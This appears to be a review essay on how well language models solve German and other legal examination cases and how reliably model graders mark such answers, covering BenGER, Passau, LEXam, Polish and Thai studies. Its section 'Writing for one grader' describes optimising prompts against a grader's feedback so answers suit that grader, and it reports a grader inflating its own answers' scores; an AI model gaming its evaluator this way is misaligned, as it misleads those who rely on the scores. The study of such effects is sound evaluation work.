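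Open-weight models are more likely to base an answer on the wrong legal norm. Such answers follow the appraisal style correctly but examine provisions that do not govern the case. One might work through every requirement of fraud when Anna has ridden off on Ben's bicycle. Each step may look right to a reader who does not know which offence the facts raise. This may be the more dangerous mistake for students learning from a model, because they need the knowledge they are trying to acquire in order to notice it.

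Models also sometimes reach conclusions that do not follow from their own reasoning. This error is easiest to see in the short questions. Nagl and colleagues found 1,541 wrong decisions among 6,365 answers, 222 of them with sound subsumption. Another 175 answers reached the right decision despite weak subsumption. Flagship models make fewer wrong decisions, but the subsumption is sound in nearly a quarter of them, compared with about a tenth for open-weight models.

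Nagl and colleagues treat these as inconsistencies, where the model's reasoning supports one answer but its final answer is the other. Some may instead be defensible answers that differ from the key, since a yes-or-no question with a fixed answer leaves little room for a second legal view.

Such contradictions seem very rare in the full case solutions (34 of 6,959 answers), but the method could easily miss them. A case solution contains dozens of intermediate conclusions, while the grader gives only one score for subsumption and one for the result. A contradiction on a minor point would hardly change either score.

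The five patterns do not explain most of the failures. About 60 per cent of the journal answers failed, or roughly 4,200. Even if every answer in the table had failed, the patterns would account for less than two fifths of these failures. The other failed answers presumably lost marks in less distinctive ways. A single answer might, for example, miss an issue, state a definition imprecisely and treat another point too briefly.

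### Differences between cases

A model that averages 62 raw points may score much higher or lower on an individual case. On the 15 new cases, each system's scores had a standard deviation of between 8 and 18 raw points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the journal cases, the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 12. One standard deviation below its average is roughly the pass mark, and one above is 11 grade points. A student who asks the same model about two cases may therefore get one solution worth 4 grade points and another worth 11, both written with equal confidence.

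Each system answered each case only once, so the data do not show how much of this variation comes from the cases and how much from chance. A language model usually picks at random among several likely next words, so a second attempt at the same case could turn out better or worse. Having each system solve each case several times would separate the two causes. A student who compares several answers may spot a bad one if chance plays a large part, but if the case is too hard for the model, the answers may all share the same mistake.

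Because of this spread, a system's average score on the 15 new cases has a margin of error of about 4 to 8 raw points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance. With the 581 journal cases, the margin shrinks to about one point. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are still too close to rank with confidence, but both are clearly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Published cases in the training data

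The journal's cases and solutions are freely available online, so developers may have trained their models on them. A model trained on a sample solution could reproduce parts of it without working out the case. Nagl and colleagues did not test for this problem, which researchers call contamination.

Their new cases offer only indirect evidence about contamination. Neither the cases nor their solutions had appeared anywhere when the systems answered them, yet the flagship models scored higher on them than on the journal cases, 65.8 raw points against 58.1. Contamination would tend to produce the opposite result. But the new cases are also simpler than many of the published ones, which could hide an advantage from memorised solutions. The systems rank similarly on both sets, but Nagl and colleagues point out that this would also happen if contamination had helped them all about equally.

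Zubaer and colleagues use a benchmark of 81 public-law cases from Passau's preparation course for the state examination, and they keep the cases and solutions private. To check whether models had nevertheless seen the solutions, they looked for the longest run of words that each answer shared with its own sample solution. They then made the same comparison with the solutions to four other cases, which use the same legal language.

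The median match was seven words with the right solution and five with the others. A memorised solution would have produced matches of dozens or hundreds of words. Only five of the roughly 2,600 answers had a match with the right solution that was at least 20 words longer than the other matches, and each time the shared text was a quotation from the case, a statute or a court decision. The test would not detect a model that had learned a solution and paraphrased it. Anyone could apply the same method to the published journal cases.

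### Full-length cases and newer models

The Passau cases are closer to the state examination than most of BenGER's. Most are based on original examination papers. On average, the facts are 924 words long, and the sample solution is 7,080 words long and cites about 52 different provisions. Zubaer and colleagues had 32 models write complete case solutions without access to statutes. Three open-weight models graded each answer from 0 to 100, and the median was used as the final score.

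Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1. The next model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 43.8, and the median of all 32 models was 30.2. Three models built or adapted for European languages or German tax law finished 19th, 25th and 28th, so general ability seems to have mattered more here than specialisation.

No human has graded these answers, and Zubaer and colleagues warn against reading the scores as examination grades. They ran Claude Opus 5 with different software from the other models and with additional instructions, which may explain part of its lead. Models that wrote longer answers tended to score higher, but it is unclear from the study whether those answers were more complete or the graders gave higher scores for length itself.

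Five models were tested on both benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison. All five scored lower on the Passau cases than on BenGER's journal cases, so generally lenient grading does not explain Claude Opus 5's score of 76.4 on the Passau cases. That score is 33 points above DeepSeek V4 Flash's, while BenGER's leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only 16 points above the same model. At first sight, this suggests great progress within a few months.

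But the Passau scores are also more spread out. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick are 19 points apart there and 10 points apart in BenGER. If scores at the top are spread out to the same degree, Claude Opus 5's lead over DeepSeek is equivalent to roughly the lead Gemini 3.1 Pro had in BenGER. Five models are too few to tell whether that is the case. The newer model may well be better, but its higher score isn't enough to show that.

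### Knowing the law and applying it

Zubaer and colleagues also asked whether models fail because they do not know the law or because they cannot apply it. In a separate task, they named a provision and asked each model to reproduce its wording from memory. Models that recalled the statutes better generally wrote better case solutions. Across the 32 models, the rank correlation between recall and case-solving performance was .92, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was still .75 after the researchers controlled for the models' general ability.

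If missing statutes were the main problem, supplying them should help a lot. Zubaer and colleagues tried this with seven open-weight models. They first added a system that searched federal and Bavarian law for relevant provisions. Even its best version found only 24 per cent of the provisions cited in the sample solutions, and no model gained more than 4.1 points. Three models showed no gain distinguishable from chance.

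Zubaer and colleagues then gave the models the full text of the provisions cited in the sample solution, which no real user could do. Scores rose by only two to six points. The models left most of this material unused, and the best of them cited just 41 per cent of the relevant provisions in its answer. Zubaer and colleagues conclude that the difficulty in solving a case lies in applying the law, not in finding the statutes.

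The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. A statute contains only part of what a candidate needs to know. Section 242, the theft provision, requires that Anna take the bicycle away, but the concept of custody, on which her case depends, comes from court decisions and legal scholarship. A model given the full text of section 242 could still fail because it does not know the definition of custody. Zubaer and colleagues' own data also suggest this, since doctrinal terms of the kind their cases raise appear in 38.5 per cent of court decisions but in only 0.39 per cent of statute passages.

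In an experiment on German employment contracts, models had to decide whether clauses were valid. Giving them full legal sources helped only moderately, while condensed guidelines for examining a clause helped more. Zubaer and colleagues plan to give models legal commentaries next. Their experiment with statutes left out Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so their results so far come from weaker models.

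### Swiss examinations and shorter questions

A larger collection of German-language law questions comes from Switzerland. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) draws on 340 examinations from 116 courses at the University of Zurich. The current version has 7,537 questions in German and English, though the older total of 4,886 still appears in places. It contains 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers assembled from the examination material. The open questions are much narrower than a German examination case, and their reference answers are about 250 words long.

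GPT-5 did best on the open questions, with 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4. The smallest Llama model scored 10.0. Three models graded each answer and the lowest score counted, which is stricter than taking the average. Fan and colleagues found that models did better in English than in German, and better on international or general questions than on Swiss law. The German and English questions come from different examinations, so language may not be the cause of the first difference. Still, a test of German law is both in German and about one country's law, so good results on English-language law examinations may not carry over to it.

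Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability. Fan and colleagues varied only the number of possible answers to 385 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69 per cent correctly with four options, but only 36 per cent with 32. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the success rate of blind guessing falls from 25 to 3 per cent. The rest suggests that the model had often found the right answer by ruling out implausible alternatives, which it cannot do in a case solution, where no alternatives are given.

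Newer models do not always do better on legal tasks. In Fan and colleagues' test, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored 12 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the open questions. In 2025, the University of Maryland's law school gave its final examinations to OpenAI's o3 and graded the answers on the same curve as its students'. The model earned grades from B to A+. A year later, GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. The researchers, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), called GPT-5.5's results good "but far short of superhuman". However, o3's grades were already so high that the scale left little room for improvement.

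LegalBench, a collection of mostly short tasks from American law, has the same limitation. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranking with 88.6 per cent, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 88.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.4. Such small differences are little help in predicting performance on longer work. Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on LegalBench but nine points behind it on the Passau cases. Zubaer and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 Argon, and these models' LegalBench scores are a poor guide to how they would solve a full German case.

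## How a model grader marks benchmark answers and how it is checked

GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap language model, graded all 7,139 model-written case solutions used for BenGER's rankings. It is also one of the 12 systems ranked. To test how reliable its scores are, Nagl and colleagues compared them with scores given by human reviewers and five other models.

### Ten criteria and 100 raw points

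The grader receives the facts of the case, the sample solution and the answer, always in that order, with no indication of who wrote the answer. The German prompt tells the grader to act as a strict but fair examiner and not to use outside sources. The grader gives a score and a paragraph of reasons for each of ten criteria. It then adds up the scores, converts the total into grade points and suggests three improvements. Nagl recommends using ordinary code for the arithmetic, because language models make mistakes when adding numbers.

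The ten criteria are the same for every case, so anything specific to a case has to come from the sample solution. The prompt describes strong, middling and weak performance on each criterion. For subsumption, an answer earns 13 to 15 points if it uses the facts consistently, 8 to 11 if it stays partly abstract, and at most 7 if it mainly states definitions without applying them.

The prompt also contains rules that German examiners know well. An answer that departs from the sample solution should earn comparable points if it is defensible and soundly argued, and the grader should deduct points for a mistake only once. Suppose a student wrongly decides that Ben lost custody of his bicycle when he went into the bakery. On that view Anna cannot have committed theft, so the student will turn to unlawful appropriation, a lesser offence that does not require taking anything away. The grader should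 deduct points for the decision on custody but assess the rest of the answer on the student's premise. According to Nagl, nobody has yet tested whether model graders of legal answers handle such cases correctly.

The table applies the criteria to an invented answer. The answer defines custody correctly and concludes that Anna committed theft, but never mentions the bakery or the missing lock. The scores are those that the prompt's descriptions suggest.

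| Criterion | Maximum | What earns full marks | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 20 | Main results match the sample solution or are equally defensible | 18 |
| Issues | 10 | No major problem overlooked | 6 |
| Legal bases | 10 | Right provisions in a logical order | 9 |
| Legal knowledge | 15 | Correct definitions, legal disputes only where needed | 13 |
| Subsumption | 15 | Consistent use of the facts | 5 |
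| Priorities and depth | 10 | Difficult points in depth, easy ones briefly | 3 |
| Method | 10 | All four steps of the appraisal style at every important point | 5 |
| Structure | 5 | Clear outline with consistent levels | 4 |
| Language | 3 | Precise legal terms | 3 |
| Formalities | 2 | Correct citations and an accurate account of the facts | 2 |
| Total | 100 | | 68 |

In BenGER's conversion table, 50 to 53 raw points give a grade of 4, 60 to 63 give a 7, and 67 to 69 give a 9. The invented answer would therefore get a 9, even though it leaves out the step that examiners value most. Subsumption, depth and method together carry only 35 points, so an answer could in principle lose all 35 and still earn 65 raw points, or 8 grade points.

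Another rule in the prompt, which denies points for legal keywords without a definition or subsumption, should prevent this by lowering the other scores as well. On the journal cases, the grader hardly ever gave an answer high marks for the result and low marks for subsumption. Models may seldom write answers with a good result but poor subsumption, or the grader may lower its score for the result when the subsumption is missing.

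The three criteria for structure, language and formalities are worth ten of the 100 points and hardly separate the models. On the journal cases, Llama 4 Maverick earned about 7.6 of these ten points and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 8.4, while they were 25 points apart on the other 90. When Nagl and colleagues recalculated the ranking without the three criteria, the order of the 12 systems did not change.

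The grader does not always give the same answer the same score. When it graded the model answers to the new cases three times, the scores for an answer had a standard deviation of about 3.5 raw points. Above the pass mark, that is roughly one grade point. An answer worth about 50 raw points could therefore pass on one run and fail on the next.

### Counting shared words instead

Text-similarity measures could compare an answer with the sample solution far more cheaply than a model grader. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and word sequences that two texts share, and METEOR also matches different forms of a word. BERTScore, MoverScore and sentence similarity turn the texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compare those. Nagl and colleagues calculated how closely each measure followed the model grader's scores and, for a small sample, the average scores of human reviewers.

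| Measure | Correlation with the grader, new cases | Correlation with the grader, journal cases | Correlation with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | .69 | .52 | .68 |
| METEOR | .61 | .45 | .72 |
| BLEU | .58 | .42 | .70 |
| MoverScore | .62 | .49 | .85 (22 solutions) |
| BERTScore | .48 | .37 | .59 (15 solutions) |
| Sentence similarity | .28 | .19 | .32 (22 solutions) |

The human column covers 45 solutions unless the table gives another number. Counting shared words works fairly well because a good German exam answer cites the same provisions and uses the same definitions as the sample solution. The measures are even better at ranking whole systems. On the journal cases, BERTScore ranks the systems in almost the same order as the model grader does (rank correlation .97). The measures are much less reliable for a single answer, since even ROUGE's correlation of .52 accounts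 for only about a quarter of the variation in scores.

On the 15 model-written solutions in BenGER's sample, the model grader's scores had a correlation of .64 with the human reviewers' average, lower than the word-overlap metrics BLEU (.70), ROUGE (.68) and METEOR (.78). With 15 solutions, these differences could easily be due to chance, but BenGER offers no evidence that the grader ranks model answers better than those metrics do.

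Counts of shared words are nevertheless unsuitable as grades. An answer that says Ben "lost" custody where the sample solution says he "kept" it would score high, because almost every other word matches. A student who defends a different view in different words gets a low score, however good the argument. The measures also provide no reasons for a score and no pass mark. Longer answers tend to share more words with the sample, although Nagl and colleagues found that length explains only part of the correlation.

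In other legal tasks, the correlation is much weaker. Nagl cites a study of legal summaries in which experts' scores correlated at .13 to .21 with ROUGE and at .07 with BERTScore. In another study, the model with the highest ROUGE score for its case-law analyses also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

### Forty-five solutions and 180 reviews

For the human check, Nagl and colleagues chose three solutions to each of the 15 new cases: one by a person working without AI, one co-written with a language model, and one by a model alone. They picked participants of middling expertise and took the model answers from 11 systems of varying strength. Three reviewers graded each solution on the same ten criteria, without knowing its origin or each other's scores. Each case's author also graded the solutions, but not blind, so the averages below exclude those grades.

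| Grader compared with the average of three reviewers | 30 solutions by people, half of them co-written | 15 solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | .76 | .64 |
| Rank correlation | .76 | .49 |
| Mean absolute error, raw points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Mean absolute error, grade points | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Cohen's kappa, pass or fail | .60 | .40 |
| Average difference, raw points | 0.0 | −0.5 |

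The headline figures of .76 and .60 apply only to the solutions that people wrote or co-wrote. The average difference was almost zero, which is reassuring for group averages, but on a single answer the grader was typically off by almost three grade points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

The reviewers also disagreed widely. Their highest and lowest scores for a solution differed by 23.9 raw points on average, or about five grade points. The average of the three reviewers' scores has a reliability of .84, so a flawless grader would correlate with it at about .92 (√.84).

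On a rough comparison of these figures, the grader seems about as good as one trained reviewer at marking solutions written by people, and worse at marking those written by models. For solutions by people, dividing the grader's .76 by .92 gives an estimated correlation of .83 with their true quality. The estimate for a single reviewer, whose reliability was .63, is .79. For solutions by models, the same calculation gives about .69 for the grader and .83 for a reviewer.

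Agreement was highest on substantive criteria such as the result and the issues, and lowest on language and formalities. Nagl and colleagues also found disagreement over solutions that used different reasoning from the sample solution to reach their result. This disagreement matters more than one over a few points for citation style, because German examiners must not mark a defensible solution as wrong.

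Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the grader scores answers merely on their resemblance to the sample solution. They subtracted the reviewers' average score from the grader's score and found that the difference fell as word overlap with the sample solution rose (correlations of −.43 to −.54). They conclude that resemblance raises the grader's scores less than it raises those of human reviewers.

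The grader may instead use a narrower range of marks than people do, marking weak answers up and strong ones down. Because strong answers share more words with the sample solution, this would produce the same negative correlation. Human reviews of individual systems suggest that this happens. Reviewers gave the two Llama 4 Maverick answers they marked an average of 20 raw points and the two Gemini 3.1 Pro answers 76, while the grader's averages over all 15 cases were 38 and 68. Two answers per system are little evidence, but if the pattern holds, the real gap between strong and weak models is wider than BenGER shows.

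### The replacement test

The replacement test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror published in 2025 as the alternative annotator test, assesses whether a model could take a reviewer's place, which correlations do not settle. It leaves out one reviewer and compares whether the model's scores or that reviewer's scores are closer to those of the remaining reviewers.

For each reviewer, the test uses two shares:

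- *ρ*(model) is the share of solutions on which the model is at least as close to the other reviewers as this reviewer is.
- *ρ*(reviewer) is the share on which this reviewer is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both shares.

The null hypothesis is that the reviewer is better by at least a tolerance *ε*:

*ρ*(reviewer) − *ρ*(model) ≥ *ε*

If the data contradict this hypothesis clearly enough, the model wins against that reviewer. A model is much cheaper than a person, so it may be an acceptable substitute even if it is slightly worse, and the tolerance allows for this. Nagl and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.15, the value that Calderon and colleagues recommend for skilled reviewers who are not experts. The winning rate *ω* is the share of reviewers against whom the model wins, and the model passes if *ω* is at least 0.5.

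Five people carried out the blind reviews. The table shows how GPT-5.4 mini did against each of them.

| Reviewer | Solutions by people | Model at least as close | Reviewer at least as close | Model wins | Solutions by models | Model at least as close | Reviewer at least as close | Model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 57% | 43% | no | 7 | 29% | 71% | no |
| B | 19 | 68% | 32% | yes | 11 | 9% | 91% | no |
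| C | 15 | 73% | 33% | yes | 9 | 67% | 33% | no |
| D | 21 | 62% | 38% | yes | 9 | 56% | 44% | no |
| E | 21 | 48% | 52% | no | 9 | 44% | 56% | no |

On solutions written by people, the model grader wins against three of five reviewers, so its winning rate is 0.60 and it passes. It was also closer than reviewer A more often than not, but 14 solutions were too few to count this as a win. On solutions written by models, it does not win against any reviewer.

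Nagl and colleagues ran the test with five other models as graders. The last two columns show how many raw points above or below the reviewers' average each model gave.

| Grader | Winning rate, solutions by people | Winning rate, solutions by models | Difference, solutions by people | Difference, solutions by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
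| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.00 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | 0.00 | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.00 | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.00 | 0.00 | +8.7 | +16.7 |

Two of the six model graders pass the test on solutions written by people, and none passes on solutions written by models. Both findings are uncertain. With only five reviewers, one more win or loss changes a grader's win rate by 0.20. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of 0.60 has a 95 per cent interval of 0.15 to 0.95, and it rose to 0.80 when Nagl and colleagues left out two solutions that Claude Opus 4.7 had failed to score. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 solutions per reviewer, but here each reviewer graded only 7 to 21 of each kind.

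The small number of solutions by models makes it especially hard for a grader to pass on them. Testing against five reviewers requires a stricter threshold for each, and with nine solutions a grader normally has to be closer than the reviewer on at least eight. Reviewer A graded only seven, so even being closer on all seven would not count as a win unless the grader also did very well against another reviewer. A winning rate of 0.00 therefore does not prove that the grader is useless on solutions by models. But the small numbers do not fully explain the result, because GPT-5.4 mini, averaged over the five reviewers, was at least as close as the reviewer on 62 per cent of solutions by people and only 41 per cent of solutions by models.

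A variant of the test uses the case author's grade as the only reference. Because the author is an expert, the tolerance rises to 0.20. GPT-5.4 mini again scores 0.60 on solutions written by people and 0.00 on solutions written by models.

The test also does not distinguish errors that can be corrected from errors that cannot. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave model answers 18 points too many, but it did so consistently: its differences from the reviewers had a standard deviation of 8.4 points, compared with 16.2 for GPT-5.4 mini. Subtracting 18 points from each of its scores might make it the better grader of model answers, though someone would have to confirm the size of the correction on new solutions.

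A model grader also passes more easily when the reviewers disagree with one another, because the standard it has to meet is then lower. Nagl reports that the grader of LEXam, the Swiss benchmark, passed against three experts who agreed only moderately with one another (QWK .49).

### What this means for a ranking of models

BenGER's ranking is based entirely on model answers, the kind of text on which its main grader fails the replacement test. Nagl and colleagues argue that the order of the systems hardly depends on the grader. They had each of the five other models regrade the answers to the new cases, and the resulting rankings correlated with the original at between .92 and .97. They also point out that all six graders do worse on solutions by models, including graders from companies whose systems do not lead the ranking. This is evidence against the idea that the main grader simply favours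 its own company's systems.

The reply is convincing for large differences between systems. Under all six graders, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 rank in the top five and Llama 4 Maverick ranks last. But a high rank correlation is not hard to reach when the best system scores almost twice as high as the worst. The order at the top changes with the grader. GPT-5.4 ranks third when graded by GPT-5.4 mini but first when graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro or Qwen3.5-397B.

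GPT-5.4 mini's scores for its own answers deserve particular caution, as the averages on the new cases show.

| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers | DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers | GPT-5.4 mini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58.9 | 56.1 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0 | 56.9 | 51.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.9 | 70.1 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.6 | 60.5 | 50.0 |
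| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.4 | 71.4 | 65.5 |

GPT-5.4 mini rates its own answers level with Claude Sonnet 4.6's and above DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The five other graders all put GPT-5.4 mini's answers 12 to 25 points below Sonnet's and 5 to 11 points below DeepSeek's. Answer length does not seem to explain the difference, because the same pattern appears with Gemini 3 Flash, whose answers were about as long. A model that gets a legal point wrong when it writes an answer may well get it wrong again when it grades one. A distortion that affects only one of 12 systems barely changes the rank correlations. GPT-5.4 mini was the only grader on the journal cases, so its place in that ranking has had no independent check.

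Pass rates depend on the grader far more than rankings do. GPT-5.4 mini passed 62 per cent of the answers to the new cases, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 58 per cent and Qwen3.5-397B passed 88 per cent. Nagl and colleagues therefore advise against reading the scores as estimates of what human reviewers would give. BenGER supports the conclusion that Gemini 3.1 Pro solves German cases better than Llama 4 Maverick, but the 83 per cent pass rate it reports for Gemini on the journal cases is much less certain.

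### High marks for failed judgments in Poland

The argument from stable rankings works only if graders that agree are probably right, but graders can also agree because they share a weakness, such as a bias toward fluent legal prose. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of a grader that missed serious legal errors.

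Karp and colleagues entered three language models in the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment. To pass, they need 50 of 100 points and must avoid fundamental errors. The official examining committee marked the models' three judgments. The researchers then had GPT-4o grade them, using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

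| Judgment by | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee would have failed all three judgments. Claude's cited provisions that do not exist, GPT-4.1's addressed a legal problem not raised by the facts, and Bielik's was dated before the appeal it decided. GPT-4o and the committee largely agreed on the language and style of the two larger models. The gap between their marks came from the substance of the law, although GPT-4o's prompt included the correct analysis.

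Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct GPT-4o's scores, because its totals are only five points apart while the committee's range from 8 to 37, and because it ranked Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's. However, Karp and colleagues graded only three texts, with a model that newer ones have since replaced. The committee also seems to have known that it was marking AI-written work, which may have made it stricter. BenGER's grader does not inflate marks on average, but its high scores for Llama 4 Maverick may reflect a milder form of GPT-4o's leniency towards bad answers.

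### One strict examiner in Thailand

The Polish committee gave a single verdict on each judgment. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 language models with three Thai examiners who disagreed among themselves, which made it possible to see which examiners the models' grades would match. The examiners and models graded the same 15 bar-examination answers from 0 to 10, and all had the question, the sample answer and the official grading regulation.

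People and models agreed about equally well on most answers. The examiners split over three answers to a question about a company director's authority. Each answer reached the right result but did not name the decisive provision, an exception that protects people who deal with the company in good faith. The regulation allows at most 1 point for a right result with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but it does not specify how to treat a missing provision. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, and the others gave them between 6 and 8.

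Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 22 of the 26 models gave scores close to those of the two generous examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. The three models that the researchers studied most closely had not simply overlooked the missing provision, since their written reasons mentioned it every time.

The three closely studied models' scores on the disputed answers look as much like a compromise as like agreement with the majority. They averaged 5.9, roughly halfway between the generous examiners' average of 6.9 and the average of all three examiners, 5.1. Akarajaradwong and colleagues counted any average of 5 or more as near the majority. The finding that the models sided with the majority also rests on three answers to one question and on a single strict examiner.

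It still shows why agreement among models is weak evidence of correct grading. Across all 15 answers, the three models agreed with each other far more closely than the examiners did (.77 against .36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Without the three disputed answers, the figures were .79 for the models and .73 for the examiners. Almost all of the models' apparent advantage therefore came from a question on which examiners could reasonably differ. A researcher who chooses a grader for its agreement with the average examiner will tend to discard any model that grades like the strict examiner.

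### Writing for one grader

A developer who tries many prompts against the same grader and keeps those with the highest scores may end up with better legal answers, or only with answers that suit that grader. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested this with questions from LEXam. A program used a grader's feedback to rewrite the answering model's instructions over six rounds. In one version the grader was Qwen3-32B, which marks leniently, and in the other it was DeepSeek-V3, which marks strictly. Each grader then marked the answers produced with the prompts tuned on the other.

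Nagl, who took part in the study, reports that prompts tuned on the strict grader overfitted to its particular preferences and carried over less well to the lenient grader. Prompts tuned on the lenient grader carried over better. A strict grader is therefore not automatically the safer choice for a benchmark. Its more detailed objections may steer prompts towards its own preferences, but this is a guess.

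BenGER's developers have published their grading prompt and criteria, so others can check the method but can also tune a system to it. Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that future systems could gain points this way without reasoning any better about law. Regrading a sample of answers with a different model, and having people grade some of them, would help to distinguish such gains from better legal reasoning.

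## How well models grade students' scripts

A model that grades students' scripts needs to get each grade right, whereas one that grades a benchmark can make many mistakes on single answers and still rank systems correctly. German researchers have compared model graders with human graders on four sets of students' scripts, all from practice papers or coursework. In the best result, GPT-5 reproduced an instructor's grades about as well as human assistants with a rubric did. But the test covered only 16 scripts, and a third of GPT-5's grades were at least two points off.

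### The first attempt

The 2024 tests in Passau, in which models could not reliably label the parts of the appraisal style, also included grading. *On the Suitability of pre-trained foundational LLMs for Analysis* (Wendlinger, Braun and colleagues, 2024) used 71 take-home papers on one criminal-law case. The students had several weeks and could consult commentaries, textbooks and databases. Research assistants had graded the papers from 0 to 18. Llama 3 and Mixtral received up to six other papers with their grades as examples, but no sample solution or rubric.

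The models' grades were no better than random guesses. Simpler grading scales, partial scores and step-by-step reasoning did not help. On English school essays, by contrast, Llama 3's scores correlated with human scores at about .66. Wendlinger and colleagues concluded that grading a full legal opinion was too complex and noisy a task for models of this calibre.

The first experiment may also have failed because the model had no sample solution or rubric. The Passau group later graded the same papers with newer models in *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), which makes it possible to separate the two explanations. They gave Llama 3.3, a successor to Llama 3, both the sample solution and a rubric, but its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with the human grades was only .06. GPT-5 reached .31 with neither. Adding a sample solution and rubric would therefore probably not have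 been enough to make the first experiment succeed, and even a much stronger model grades poorly without them.

### Practice papers in Bielefeld and Munich

Strecker and colleagues tested two grading systems on practice papers that students had typed. KlausurenKIste comes from a start-up that grew out of the University of Cologne, and DeepWrite comes from a publicly funded research project in Passau. Both development teams were partners in the study, so it is not an independent test, although it reports many unflattering results.

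KlausurenKIste splits a script at the student's own paragraphs and compares each one with the matching part of the sample solution. DeepWrite grades the script as a whole or in large sections. KlausurenKIste's method produces more precise comments, but it gave credit for correct statements in logically wrong places because it graded each paragraph in isolation.

The first trial took place in Bielefeld in December 2024, with 14 scripts on the enforcement of judgments and one human grader. KlausurenKIste's grades differed from the human grader's by 2.93 points on average, and DeepWrite's by 3.64 points. KlausurenKIste did better on this measure, but giving every script a 9 would have reduced the average difference to 2.14 points. KlausurenKIste gave 11 of the 14 scripts a 6, 7 or 8. It gave a 5 to the script that the human grader rated highest, with 13 points, and an 8 to the one rated lowest,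 with 3 points. The correlation with the human grades, calculated from the published data, is −.28 for KlausurenKIste and .51 for DeepWrite.

Both systems also awarded points for an issue that a student had not discussed. KlausurenKIste repeatedly criticised students for not distinguishing between several legal remedies, although the sample solution only required them to identify the right one briefly.

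For the second trial, in Munich in June 2025, the researchers chose 16 scripts in administrative law that covered as much of the grading scale as possible. Martin Heidebach, who had set the case, graded them with his own rubric. Fourteen other people, all with at least 9 points in the first examination, then graded the same scripts for 8 euros each. Six had only the sample solution, while the other eight also had Heidebach's rubric and a table for converting raw points into grade points.

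| Human graders in Munich | Without rubric (6 people) | With rubric (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between highest and lowest grade | 5.25 | 2.94 |
| The same for the five weakest scripts | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Largest gap for any script | 11 | 6 |
| Average standard deviation | 2.01 | 1.08 |

Using a rubric reduced the gap between the highest and lowest grades by 44 per cent, from a level similar to the 6.47 points that Hufeld found. The true effect is probably a little larger, because each script had eight grades with the rubric and six without it, and a larger set of grades normally has a wider range. One weak script received between 0 and 6 points without the rubric, but only 2 or 3 with it.

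The rubric brought the graders' marks closer to each other and to those of Heidebach, who had written it. The graders may simply have adopted Heidebach's view of how much each part of the case was worth. This means that students who sit the same paper face the same standard, but not that the standard is correct.

The two systems graded each script with GPT-4o and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, once with the rubric and once without. The table shows how far their grades were, on average, from a weighted average of all the human grades, in which Heidebach's counted twice.

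| System and model | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| KlausurenKIste, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.79 | 1.57 |
| KlausurenKIste, GPT-4o | 2.74 | 2.42 |
| DeepWrite, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.64 | 2.12 |
| DeepWrite, GPT-4o | 1.95 | 2.50 |

The rubric helped in three of the four cases, and it helped Gemini far more than GPT-4o. Strecker and colleagues suspect that KlausurenKIste benefited because a rubric assigns points to sections of the solution, which matches how the system works.

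They also report that grades from the best version of each system varied less around the human average than grades from people without a rubric. However, they acknowledge that they picked these two versions out of eight after seeing which came closest. A university would have to choose a version in advance.

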